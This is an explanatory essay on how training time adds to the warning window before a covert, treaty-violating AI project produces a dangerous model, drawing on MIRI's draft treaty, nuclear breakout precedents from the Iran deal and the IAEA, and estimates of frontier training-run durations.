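# How Training Time Adds to the Warning of a Covert AI Project

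## Chip limits, hidden clusters and the stages of a covert AI project

A covert AI project is a secret effort to train an advanced AI model in breach of an international agreement. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have drafted some, mostly because they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking, could end in catastrophe or human extinction. These drafts rely heavily on controlling the specialised computer chips that developers use to train AI. Under any of them, a state could sign, hide some of its chips and train a dangerous model anyway. Other states would have to notice and step in before the model was ready. The time they have depends on how fast the violator can turn the hidden chips into a working computer and how long that computer must then run to train the model. This training time can add months.

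### Why the proposals start with chips

Progress in AI comes from computing power, algorithms and data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a durable halt has to deal with all three, since gains in one can make up for limits on another. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely.

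Chips are easier to police than algorithms or data. People can share an algorithm in conversation and copy data easily, but chips have to be manufactured, and very few companies can make good enough ones. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only one firm, ASML, produces. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly all the chips made.

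Governments would rather forbid dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Chips also offer a way round this problem, because the amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and developers can estimate it beforehand.

A ban on large training runs would still be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards and not to count on finding secret data centres. A hidden site may escape notice. Engineers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several places, so several smaller data centres can do the work of one large one, and a violator would have good reason to train that way. Limits on stockpiles and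 on the size of clusters (sets of chips connected to work together) are meant to keep anyone from gathering enough unmonitored computing power for a dangerous run.

*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes another chip-control proposal, in which the United States and China jointly license chip sales. Its designers estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 15,000 in every million unaccounted for. Most chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to conceal, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The estimate comes from people who favour the plan, and no government has tried the search, so the number still hidden could well be larger.

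### Operations, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers train a model by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights whenever it makes mistakes. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model, run it and train it further, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can continue training from them after an interruption or on different hardware.

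The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a computer's speed. The usual yardstick for speed is the Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform about a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips with that combined speed.

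Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so their utilisation, the share of top speed they deliver, is often 30 to 50 percent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing resources behind AI, 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30 percent utilisation perform around 10^24 FLOP.

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This phase usually takes more computation than post-training, and at the leading companies it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training turns the base model into something useful, such as a system that reasons through hard problems or carries out tasks on a computer. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

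### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and centres on four numerical limits.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Scale in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-V3, a leading open Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 |
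| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24, many with public weights |
| Any training run above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Models of this size had so far seemed harmless |
| A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored site | About $500,000 of chips, the cluster of a well-funded university lab |

The draft limits post-training separately because nobody can recall the weights of existing models that thousands of people have downloaded. It counts any further training of an older model as post-training and tries to stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the main ban below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin in case better training methods get more capability out of the same computation. The draft also restricts research into such methods.

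The cluster rule supports the training bans. Inspectors cannot count the operations on a machine they don't know about, so the draft limits how fast an unmonitored machine can be. A training run of forbidden size would then take impractically long on it. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every larger cluster into a declared facility. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, provided nobody networked them into something bigger. The definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips that work together over a network, and chips with a fast enough connection between their housings. This should stop an owner from declaring one machine as several smaller ones.

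Most chips survive under this plan because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the use of existing AI. They acknowledge that a government that decided to break the agreement could seize or uncover a stock of chips and move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the industry behind them. They are relying on good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter delay. Whether those are enough depends a great deal on how short the delay is.

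No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for one did not exist. The United States and China have started to talk, though none of the following steps limits chips or training. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that officials would hold the first meeting by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described a planned channel for handling AI-related incidents. At the end of November, the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

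### From hidden chips to a usable model

Suppose that a treaty like MIRI's did come into force and a state set out to cheat. It would have to get through roughly this sequence:

1. Officials obtain chips, through smuggling or secret purchases, or hold back part of the stock that they should have declared.
2. Engineers install the chips, connect them and supply them with power. The result is a covert cluster.
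3. Researchers run experiments to choose their training methods and data.
4. They pretrain a model.
5. They post-train it for the work they want it to do.
6. They test whether it has the capability they were after.
7. They put it to use, for instance in cyberattacks, weapons design or further AI research.

The stages need not follow the listed order strictly, since experiments can begin long before the cluster is ready. Scher cites an investigation which found that developers had worked out around half of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without registration, though the research itself might still be illegal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Other experiments are harder to do early. Practitioners whom Scher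 quotes say that many ideas that work on a small scale disappoint on a large one, so a careful team would want to run some trials on the full cluster before committing it to a long training run.

Assembly can also overlap with training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was training its Grok models on its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, while it expanded the cluster from 100,000 chips to 200,000. A covert project could start training on the first part of its hardware and add the rest later. Developers can test a model before pretraining ends, because a checkpoint is a working model. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors may ask for checkpoints from legal runs and halt a run if what they find worries them. A violator could examine its own checkpoints and discover that it had what it wanted ahead of schedule. Developers normally alternate between post-training and testing until the model is good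 enough.

Some stages of a project have to wait for others. Pretraining cannot start until a reasonable number of chips are working together, and it consists of a long series of adjustments to the model, each building on the one before. Post-training needs a base model, which the project can train itself or get from elsewhere. Overlapping the stages can shorten the programme considerably, but a project that starts from nothing still has to do the main training run.

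Open projects give some idea of how long assembly takes. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, is the usual example of a fast one. NVIDIA (2024) reported that it and xAI had built the facility and its 100,000-chip machine in 122 days, and that training started 19 days after the first cabinet of chips arrived. NVIDIA was advertising its networking equipment at the time and did not say how many chips were running on the first day of training. Epoch AI accepts the 122-day figure but considers one to two years more typical for a data centre of this class. When it tracks even larger American sites, it assumes by default that they take 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, so the 19 days at Memphis also look exceptional.

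It is hard to know which of these figures suits a covert builder. xAI could order equipment openly and call on its suppliers for help, while a secret project would have to hide its purchases, staff and electricity supply. But it would probably be smaller, and it might start with advantages that xAI lacked. Epoch AI puts the usual delay for buying tens of thousands of chips at about half a year, much of it spent on negotiation and delivery. A state that had already set chips aside would skip that wait, and if it had also prepared a building, it might need only weeks or a few months to get a cluster running.

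When a covert cluster is switched on, the violator does not yet have a dangerous model. It must still complete the main training run, post-training and testing, and during that time an insider may talk or an intelligence service may find the site. The warning window runs from the first sign that others could detect to the completion of the dangerous model, and it may begin well before the cluster is switched on. Training time therefore counts toward the warning, and an analyst who left it out could conclude that other governments would have almost no time to react.

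## Where to stop the clock: a working cluster or a trained model

The argument for counting training time has three premises. Idle chips do no harm, so a treaty has to prevent dangerous models. Creating a new dangerous model requires a training run. A training run takes time, even on very good hardware. If all three hold, the clock should run until the model is trained.

Each premise has limits. A violator could use hidden chips to run many copies of an existing model, which would require no training if that model were already dangerous. Stolen or public weights could also replace much of a training run. The third premise establishes only that training takes some time, which could be days or most of a year.

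MIRI's draft treaty relies on this reasoning in leaving small clusters unregistered. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers (which chips process faster than 16-bit ones), would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They also define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, so a working cluster is only one stage of a breakout.

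Ending the count at the trained model instead of the working cluster adds the full length of the training run to the warning time, as long as the two stages don't overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a violator needs three months to assemble a cluster and then six to train the model. If foreign intelligence picks up the first sign after two months, other governments have one month before the cluster is working and seven before the model is trained. If the first sign comes after four months, the cluster has already been working for a month, but governments still have five months to act before the model is trained. With assembly time A, training time T and a first sign after S months, the warning time is A − S if the count ends at the cluster and A + T − S if it ends at the model.

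The count should stop by the end of training rather than continue until the violator uses the model, because seizing the cluster achieves little once the model is finished. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for enforcing training limits by monitoring chips, points out that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Shavit therefore tied the timing of inspections to the training run. Inspectors would normally catch a violation within a set number of days after the run ended, but they could set a lower threshold and check continuously to catch it earlier.

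### What breakout time meant for Iran

Nuclear negotiators also had to decide where to stop the clock, and they chose a point before a weapon was built. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which set out the framework for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, defined the breakout timeline as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that produces the explosion) for one weapon. American officials put this time at two to three months and expected the deal to lengthen it to at least a year for at least ten years.

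The one-year figure was a political target from the start. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to seek it. Secretary of State John Kerry promised it repeatedly, and FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) predicted that he would make it his main selling point in Congress. Iran International's *US Officials* notes that the final deal does not mention 12 months. The deal limits machines and material, and analysts calculated the time from those limits.

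Uranium is useful in a bomb only if it contains a high share of the isotope uranium-235, and Iran used centrifuges to raise that share. Under the framework, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and only 5,060 of those would enrich uranium. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 kilograms, enriched to 3.67 percent uranium-235.

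*Coming Up Short*, a deliberately crude calculation by an analyst of the talks, shows roughly how these limits add up to a year. One bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, and making that much takes about 1,000 kilograms at 3.67 percent. Starting with 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed seven months to produce the rest and just under two more to enrich it to 90 percent. Rearranging the centrifuges would have taken up some of the remaining time. Iran has since developed much better centrifuges and installs them faster. If it still has enough machines to keep up that pace, the same limits would now provide only four to five months. A limit on equipment, whether centrifuges or chips, guarantees a given delay only as long as the technology stays the same.

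All of these figures cover only the time needed to produce the material. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the milestone is enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb, and that the gas is not itself a usable weapon. Engineers would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, surround it with explosives and fit the device to a missile. Crisis Group estimates that these steps would take another 6 to 18 months. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former American officials expected them to take about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. The official measure may therefore have left out the longer part of the work.

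One reason to leave out the weapon-building stage is that outsiders might not see it. Iran enriched uranium with thousands of centrifuges at plants that inspectors visited regularly. The resulting 25 kilograms take up about a litre and a half as metal, and a team could work on them almost anywhere. IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* cites a research institute's view that Iran would probably build the weapon at secret sites and might go undetected until it carried out a test. The Arms Control Association agrees that this stage is easier to hide and that progress is harder to measure. It adds that producing the material is arguably the hardest step and takes the most resources.

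Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* criticized the shortcut for ignoring the time needed to make the material usable in a bomb. The Arms Control Association made the same criticism and argued that other governments could still intervene while Iran was building the weapon.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, ends its count a little later. It uses "conversion time", the time needed to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a nuclear device. The agency's safeguards glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of the same materials, one to three months for material inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.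 The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older edition of the glossary, in which the agency advised that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors therefore have to check a store of weapon-grade metal far more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

Conversion time assumes that a cheating state has already built the necessary workshops, had its engineers practise on substitute materials, and finished and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. The IAEA also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the device. It based its inspection rules for every state on these assumptions because it could not rule out that a state had made such preparations.

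Applying the same caution to AI would mean assuming that the violator had already built its cluster, chosen its methods and prepared its data. Nearly all of the warning would then come from the training run, and none from assembling the cluster. The agency's practice is a better precedent for counting training time than the Iran deal is.

It also shows that a stage can count even if nobody watches it. Inspectors have to notice that material has gone missing from a declared store, while the conversion itself might take place in a workshop they never find. But if the alarm came only at the deadline, other governments would have little more time to respond than it takes to assemble the device. A covert AI project built on chips that nobody ever declared would not set off even that alarm.

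### When a stage counts as warning

Nuclear practice suggests three conditions for counting a stage of a secret project as warning. The violator must be unable to skip the stage. Others must be able to detect the project by then, either from the stage itself or from something earlier, and they must still be able to stop the project. Enrichment at an inspected plant meets all three conditions. Weapon-building can't be skipped either, but others would struggle to detect the project by then, or to stop it once the material has disappeared into an unknown workshop.

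Nobody can train a large model without first assembling a cluster, but that stage may not be safe to count. A state could do much of the work before it signed, or during the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registration, and the stage would then be over before anyone started watching for it. If the state had to build later, purchases and construction might reveal the project, although *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites even of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. The third condition is the easiest to meet at this stage, because no dangerous weights exist yet and taking the chips ends the project.

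Training is harder to do in advance. A state could train up to the limit before the treaty took effect, which would leave less to do afterwards. But if it wants a model well beyond anything that exists, it has to do the remaining computation on the hidden cluster.

Training might resemble weapon-building in being hard to detect. If outsiders can't see a run, the reason for leaving weapon-building out of the Iran figures would apply to training too. Physically, though, a large run is much more like enrichment, because a whole plant has to operate more or less continuously until the job is done, using electricity and needing technicians. In an extreme example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a finished data centre on the seabed would be much harder to detect than one under construction, but that the maintenance needed during a long run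 might still be clearly detectable. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) aims to find hidden chips within the time a covert run would take.

Iran's enrichment programme is only partly comparable. The usual breakout figures assumed that Iran would use all its available material and equipment, much of it under inspection, so a rush to build a bomb would have been visible early. Defense One notes that a project confined to secret sites would have taken Iran much longer. A hidden AI cluster has no inspectors, and it need not look any different on the day training starts. Training time gives other governments more chances to find the project but doesn't guarantee that they will.

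Cutting off the power or seizing the chips halts a training run, and an early checkpoint may be of little use. But engineers with a second cluster can move a checkpoint there and continue, and towards the end of a run the latest checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The last few weeks of a run are therefore less useful as warning than the first few. Even so, training meets the conditions about as well as assembly does. Assembly is easier to see and to stop, but a patient violator can also finish it beforehand.

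### A pause threshold based on breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal published online suggested defining an AI pause by its breakout time. Governments would decide which models to permit based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from those models to a gravely dangerous one, meaning one that could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. The proposal cites the Iran deal as its precedent, but it counts the time all the way to the dangerous capability.

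The author wants a target of at least two to three years because forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, and the margin is meant to give confidence that the true figure is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. It would be acceptable for a three-year target to turn out to be one year, but not for a one-year target to turn out to be four months. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings annually.

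The limits would also change. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge would consider lowering the permitted level of capability. If someone released the weights of a forbidden model, the authority would reduce the number of chips that any one owner could hold. The author thinks fully self-improving AI may be only one or two years away at the present pace, so reaching the target could require governments to destroy the weights of some existing models.

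This reasoning depends on the claim that AI progress speeds up as it approaches the danger point. Better models help researchers build the next ones, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A harmless model could therefore still be too close to a dangerous one. The author argues that uranium is different because having half the material for a bomb does not speed up getting the other half.

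That is true of quantity, but not of enrichment level. The Arms Control Association explains that reaching 20 percent uranium-235 already takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach 90 percent. The last stretch is therefore short for uranium too, although for a different reason, since enriched uranium does not help anyone run centrifuges. The negotiators responded by limiting Iran to 3.67 percent. The nuclear precedent thus supports the proposal's main idea of setting a limit well short of the danger point, even though the author overstates the contrast.

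How much AI progress would speed up is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress, on the model's scale of capability, takes only the last three. But the model is calibrated on the assumption that research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start with the same computing power. The result shows how such a speed-up would affect a timetable, but it isn't evidence that the speed-up would happen.

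Gan also looked at a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It takes longer than six because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and that source dries up as the gap closes. The leader is safe only if

*detection delay + time to respond < follower's catch-up time*

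or if the pause is due to end, leaving the leader free to restart, before the follower could catch up. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months while the pause lasts. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and to 5.74 after two, though neither side has broken the rules. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would be adequate at the start. If the follower began to cheat in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the rule and still be too late.

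Gan's count ends when the follower catches up, but a dangerous model might come sooner or later than that. The numbers are illustrative, and a treaty that stopped the growth in computing power would remove the cause of the decline. Still, the example supports the September proposal on one point, that governments would have to keep recalculating breakout time. Estimating it at all is the harder problem. Governments can't say that a permitted model is three years from a dangerous one without knowing roughly what the dangerous one requires, and nobody knows that yet.

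### The case for the cluster

Not knowing when a model will become dangerous is one of the best reasons to stop the clock at the working cluster. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on MIRI's treaty plans, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. If a dangerous model emerged earlier in a training run than anyone expected, a government that had counted the whole run as warning time would find out too late.

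Clusters are also much easier to define and check than models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Inspecting chips looks feasible on a very large scale. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) imagines a world with 2.5 billion usable chips, in which a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it. The paper estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories. The chip figures apply only to chips that inspectors can get to, so they are of little use for judging the chance of finding a hidden stock. But nobody can make even this sort of estimate for a half-finished model, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret run is a tenth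 or nine tenths complete.

Some treaty designers already stop the clock when a country acquires the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how much notice a state should have to give before it withdraws from an agreement. It considers a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. It treats that country as roughly level with the leading members from then on, before any training has taken place.

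Another reason for a cautious government to ignore training time is that it may never detect the training run. If it allows more hidden chips because training is slow, and then fails to notice the training, it has given up protection without gaining any time to respond.

The argument that chips are easy to count is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can't tell from the count which clusters matter. Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms and distributed training make it hard to dismiss any site as too small. Deciding whether a hidden cluster "works" requires specifying what it must be able to train and how soon. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents came partly from a calculation of that kind, so training time is already part of the cluster marker.

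Uncertainty about when a model becomes dangerous is a more serious difficulty, but governments can partly avoid it by timing the run to a fixed number of operations. If they know a cluster's speed, they can divide to find when it would pass 10^24 operations. If they fear that a smaller run could be dangerous, they can choose a smaller number, which shortens the training time they count on. That time falls to zero only if they believe the violator could reach its goal with almost no further training.

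The worry about unseen runs is justified when governments are deciding how many chips to leave unmonitored, because they should be slow to rely on training time that they may not notice passing. The worry matters much less once someone has found the cluster, because governments then know they have the rest of the run. The same is true for a state that wants to leave an agreement because an outsider has acquired the chips for a large run. If the state must give four months' notice and the outsider's run takes six months, the state is free to act two months before the model is finished. If the clock stopped when the cluster was ready, the state would seem to be four months too late.

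Counting too little time can also be dangerous. The Arms Control Association warns that a narrow focus on breakout creates the impression that others must stop a state before it has enough material for a bomb, and that governments may use that impression to justify a military strike. A government that believed a hidden cluster was as bad as a finished model would feel similar pressure to bomb the site the day it found it. If it knew the training run had months to go, it could use some of that time to check the evidence and demand an inspection.

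## How long frontier training runs take

A training run lasts as long as the cluster needs to get through the necessary operations:

*training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)*

Suppose a violator has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents and wants a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days. Call this the reference run. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many chips a state could hide or how much computation a dangerous model would need.

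A run of this size is realistic for a leading company. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though not steadily. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Given this growth, and because companies often don't publish their figures, someone has probably made a larger run by now. The cluster is modest by commercial standards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

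The reference cluster would pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in about seven hours. So the full 146 days count as warning only if the model stays harmless until near the end.

Utilisation also makes a large difference. The same run takes 117 days at 50 percent and 195 days at 30 percent, and real projects vary even more widely. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance reached 55 percent on 12,288 chips, which would cut the reference run to 106 days. Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, and less for reinforcement learning, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. On those figures, 40 percent is rather optimistic for the violator, which makes it a fairly cautious choice for estimating the warning.

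### Testing the formula on a real run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check the formula. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or part of one). Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights at a time, and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company had 6,144 Nvidia chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, and averaged 18 percent utilisation. The formula gives 15.5 days, but the run took 21.9 days.

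Most of the gap between 15.5 and 21.9 days is time that added nothing to the finished model. By Reflection AI's count, only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into training steps that were kept in that model. Dividing 15.5 days by 0.77 gives about 20 days, close to the actual 21.9.

The run broke down and recovered 103 times. Training usually resumed within ten minutes, but the chips then took most of an hour to return to full speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before they reached it. The company also used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Engineers installed a batch of saved-up fixes before the last fifth of the run, when the productive share rose to 92 percent.

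Interruptions like these are normal on large clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected ones in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Meta kept the chips working productively more than 90 percent of the time because it had automated most of the recovery. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a productive share of 90 percent on about 8,000 chips, with 51 hours lost. The chips ran slowly for 18 of those hours and did not train at all for 14. Another 6.5 hours went to repeating steps after engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint. ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips.

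The reference run would take 151 days instead of 146 at 97 percent, 163 days at 90 percent, and 190 days at Beam's 77 percent. These companies were all using far fewer than 100,000 chips, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) warns that faults become more frequent as clusters and models grow. Without good automation, stopping a job, finding the fault and restarting can take hours or days.

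A secret site might well lose more time to breakdowns than a commercial one. Reflection AI's provider repaired most power faults promptly, and the company could hand broken machines to the vendor. A covert team would have to keep its own spares and do its own repairs. But it might be very good at this, so other governments would be unwise to rely on breakdowns for extra warning.

A developer that abandons a run loses weeks or months of training, rather than the hours lost by going back to a checkpoint. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues point out in *The longest training run* (2022) that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away a half-finished run. If a violator abandoned the reference run halfway through and started again from scratch, it would need 219 days of computing in total.

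### How long recent runs have lasted

Developers seldom publish the length of a run, so some of the durations below are estimates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4.5 from satellite images of the data centre and the run's likely dates, May to September 2024. Microsoft's model lost 51 hours of training time, and the other 90 percent of the run was productive, which implies a run of about 510 hours.

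| Model | Stage | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Main run | About 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | 90 to 100 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Main run | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | 90 to 165 days |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, 2026) | Pretraining | About 8,000 GB200s | About 21 days |
| Beam (Reflection AI, 2026) | Pretraining | 6,144 | 21.9 days |
| Beam | Further training on long texts and specialised data | Not stated here | 3.9 days |
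| Beam | Reinforcement learning | About 10,500 GB300s | About 4 weeks |

The two models from 2026 took only three weeks to pretrain because they are small by leading companies' standards. By the same rule of thumb, Microsoft's took about 6 × 10^24 operations and Beam's about half that, roughly a hundredth of what Grok 4 took. They show how quickly a company with several thousand modern chips can pass MIRI's limit, but they are poor guides to the length of a frontier run. GPT-4.5 is a better guide, and the reference run falls within its estimated range.

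Beam's reinforcement learning lasted longer than its pretraining and occupied more chips, using more than twice as much chip time in total. Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks during this stage. Chips spend much of their time producing such attempts, and utilisation is low. Performance was still improving when Reflection AI ended reinforcement learning, so there was no natural finishing point. If the 5 × 10^26 operations in the reference run covered only pretraining, a violator that wanted a capable agent might need several more weeks, or it could stop early and accept a weaker model.

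Epoch AI found estimates of training time for 38 language models published since 2020 that were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. An older Epoch AI analysis, which began in 2018, put the factor at 1.53. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation, and faster chips and larger clusters accounted for most of the rest.

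Epoch AI's central estimate is that the trend will reach 8.6 months in May 2027. The same trend implies that a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take between seven and eight months, longer than any run in the table. The longest recent runs may be secret, or growth in training time may have slowed. Either way, the trend reflects the choices of companies whose chip stocks are growing fast, and a violator with a fixed stock would face different choices.

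### Why companies don't train for years

The 8.6-month figure is an economic limit. A developer whose training run would take longer than that does better to wait for cheaper chips and better methods before starting.

Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline D, who has to choose a starting time S. Progress makes computation cheaper at a rate g, so the budget buys e^(gS) times as much computing speed at time S as it did at the outset. The chips then run until the deadline. The total computation is proportional to

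*e^(gS) × (D − S)*

which is greatest when g × (D − S) = 1. The best length for the run, D − S, is therefore 1/g.

Better algorithms count in the same way, because they get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. In continuous terms, g is the natural logarithm of 3 plus that of 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. For a run of that length, waiting a month to start gains about 12 percent from progress and loses about 12 percent of the training time. A developer planning a longer run would gain more by waiting a month than it would lose in training time.

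The interval around this estimate runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain (the plausible range is 2 to 6 times a year). Epoch AI has since raised its figure for growth in chip performance per dollar to 1.49 times a year, which would lower the limit to 8.0 months.

Earlier versions produced very different results. With hardware progress alone, Sevilla and colleagues found a best length of 3.6 years. Adding their 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress cut it to 1.2 years, and adding the growth in companies' budgets cut it to 6.5 months. Epoch AI has dropped budgets from its main estimate because a company can add newly bought chips during a run and so has less reason to wait for the money. All these figures are probably too high, since uncertainty discourages developers from committing chips for long. A developer that rents its chips has even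 more reason to wait, and can then rent a great many for a short time.

In 2023 a student with a mentor at Epoch tested the theory against 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not seem to be making the trade-off that the theory describes. Their chips were two and a half years old on average, and those who trained for longer did not have worse ones. Practitioners said progress was too hard to predict to plan around. The student was more than 95 percent confident that the theory did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, but still thought most of the limits plausible.

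An Epoch researcher later replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected training runs to stay under about a year for as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the limit fits past runs even though developers don't calculate it. But the limit depends on rapid progress and commercial competition, and an effective halt would remove much of both.

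### How long a violator might be willing to train

A halt lowers g because MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods, and a violator could not simply order the latest chips. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year and the violator had no prospect of better hardware, the best length for a run would be about two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* likewise says that developers might train for more than a year if they thought progress was slowing.

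Longer runs would give other governments more time but would also make smaller clusters useful. At the same utilisation, about 13,000 H100-equivalents could complete the reference run in three years. Inspectors would be wrong to ignore a cluster of that size just because no company trains for that long.

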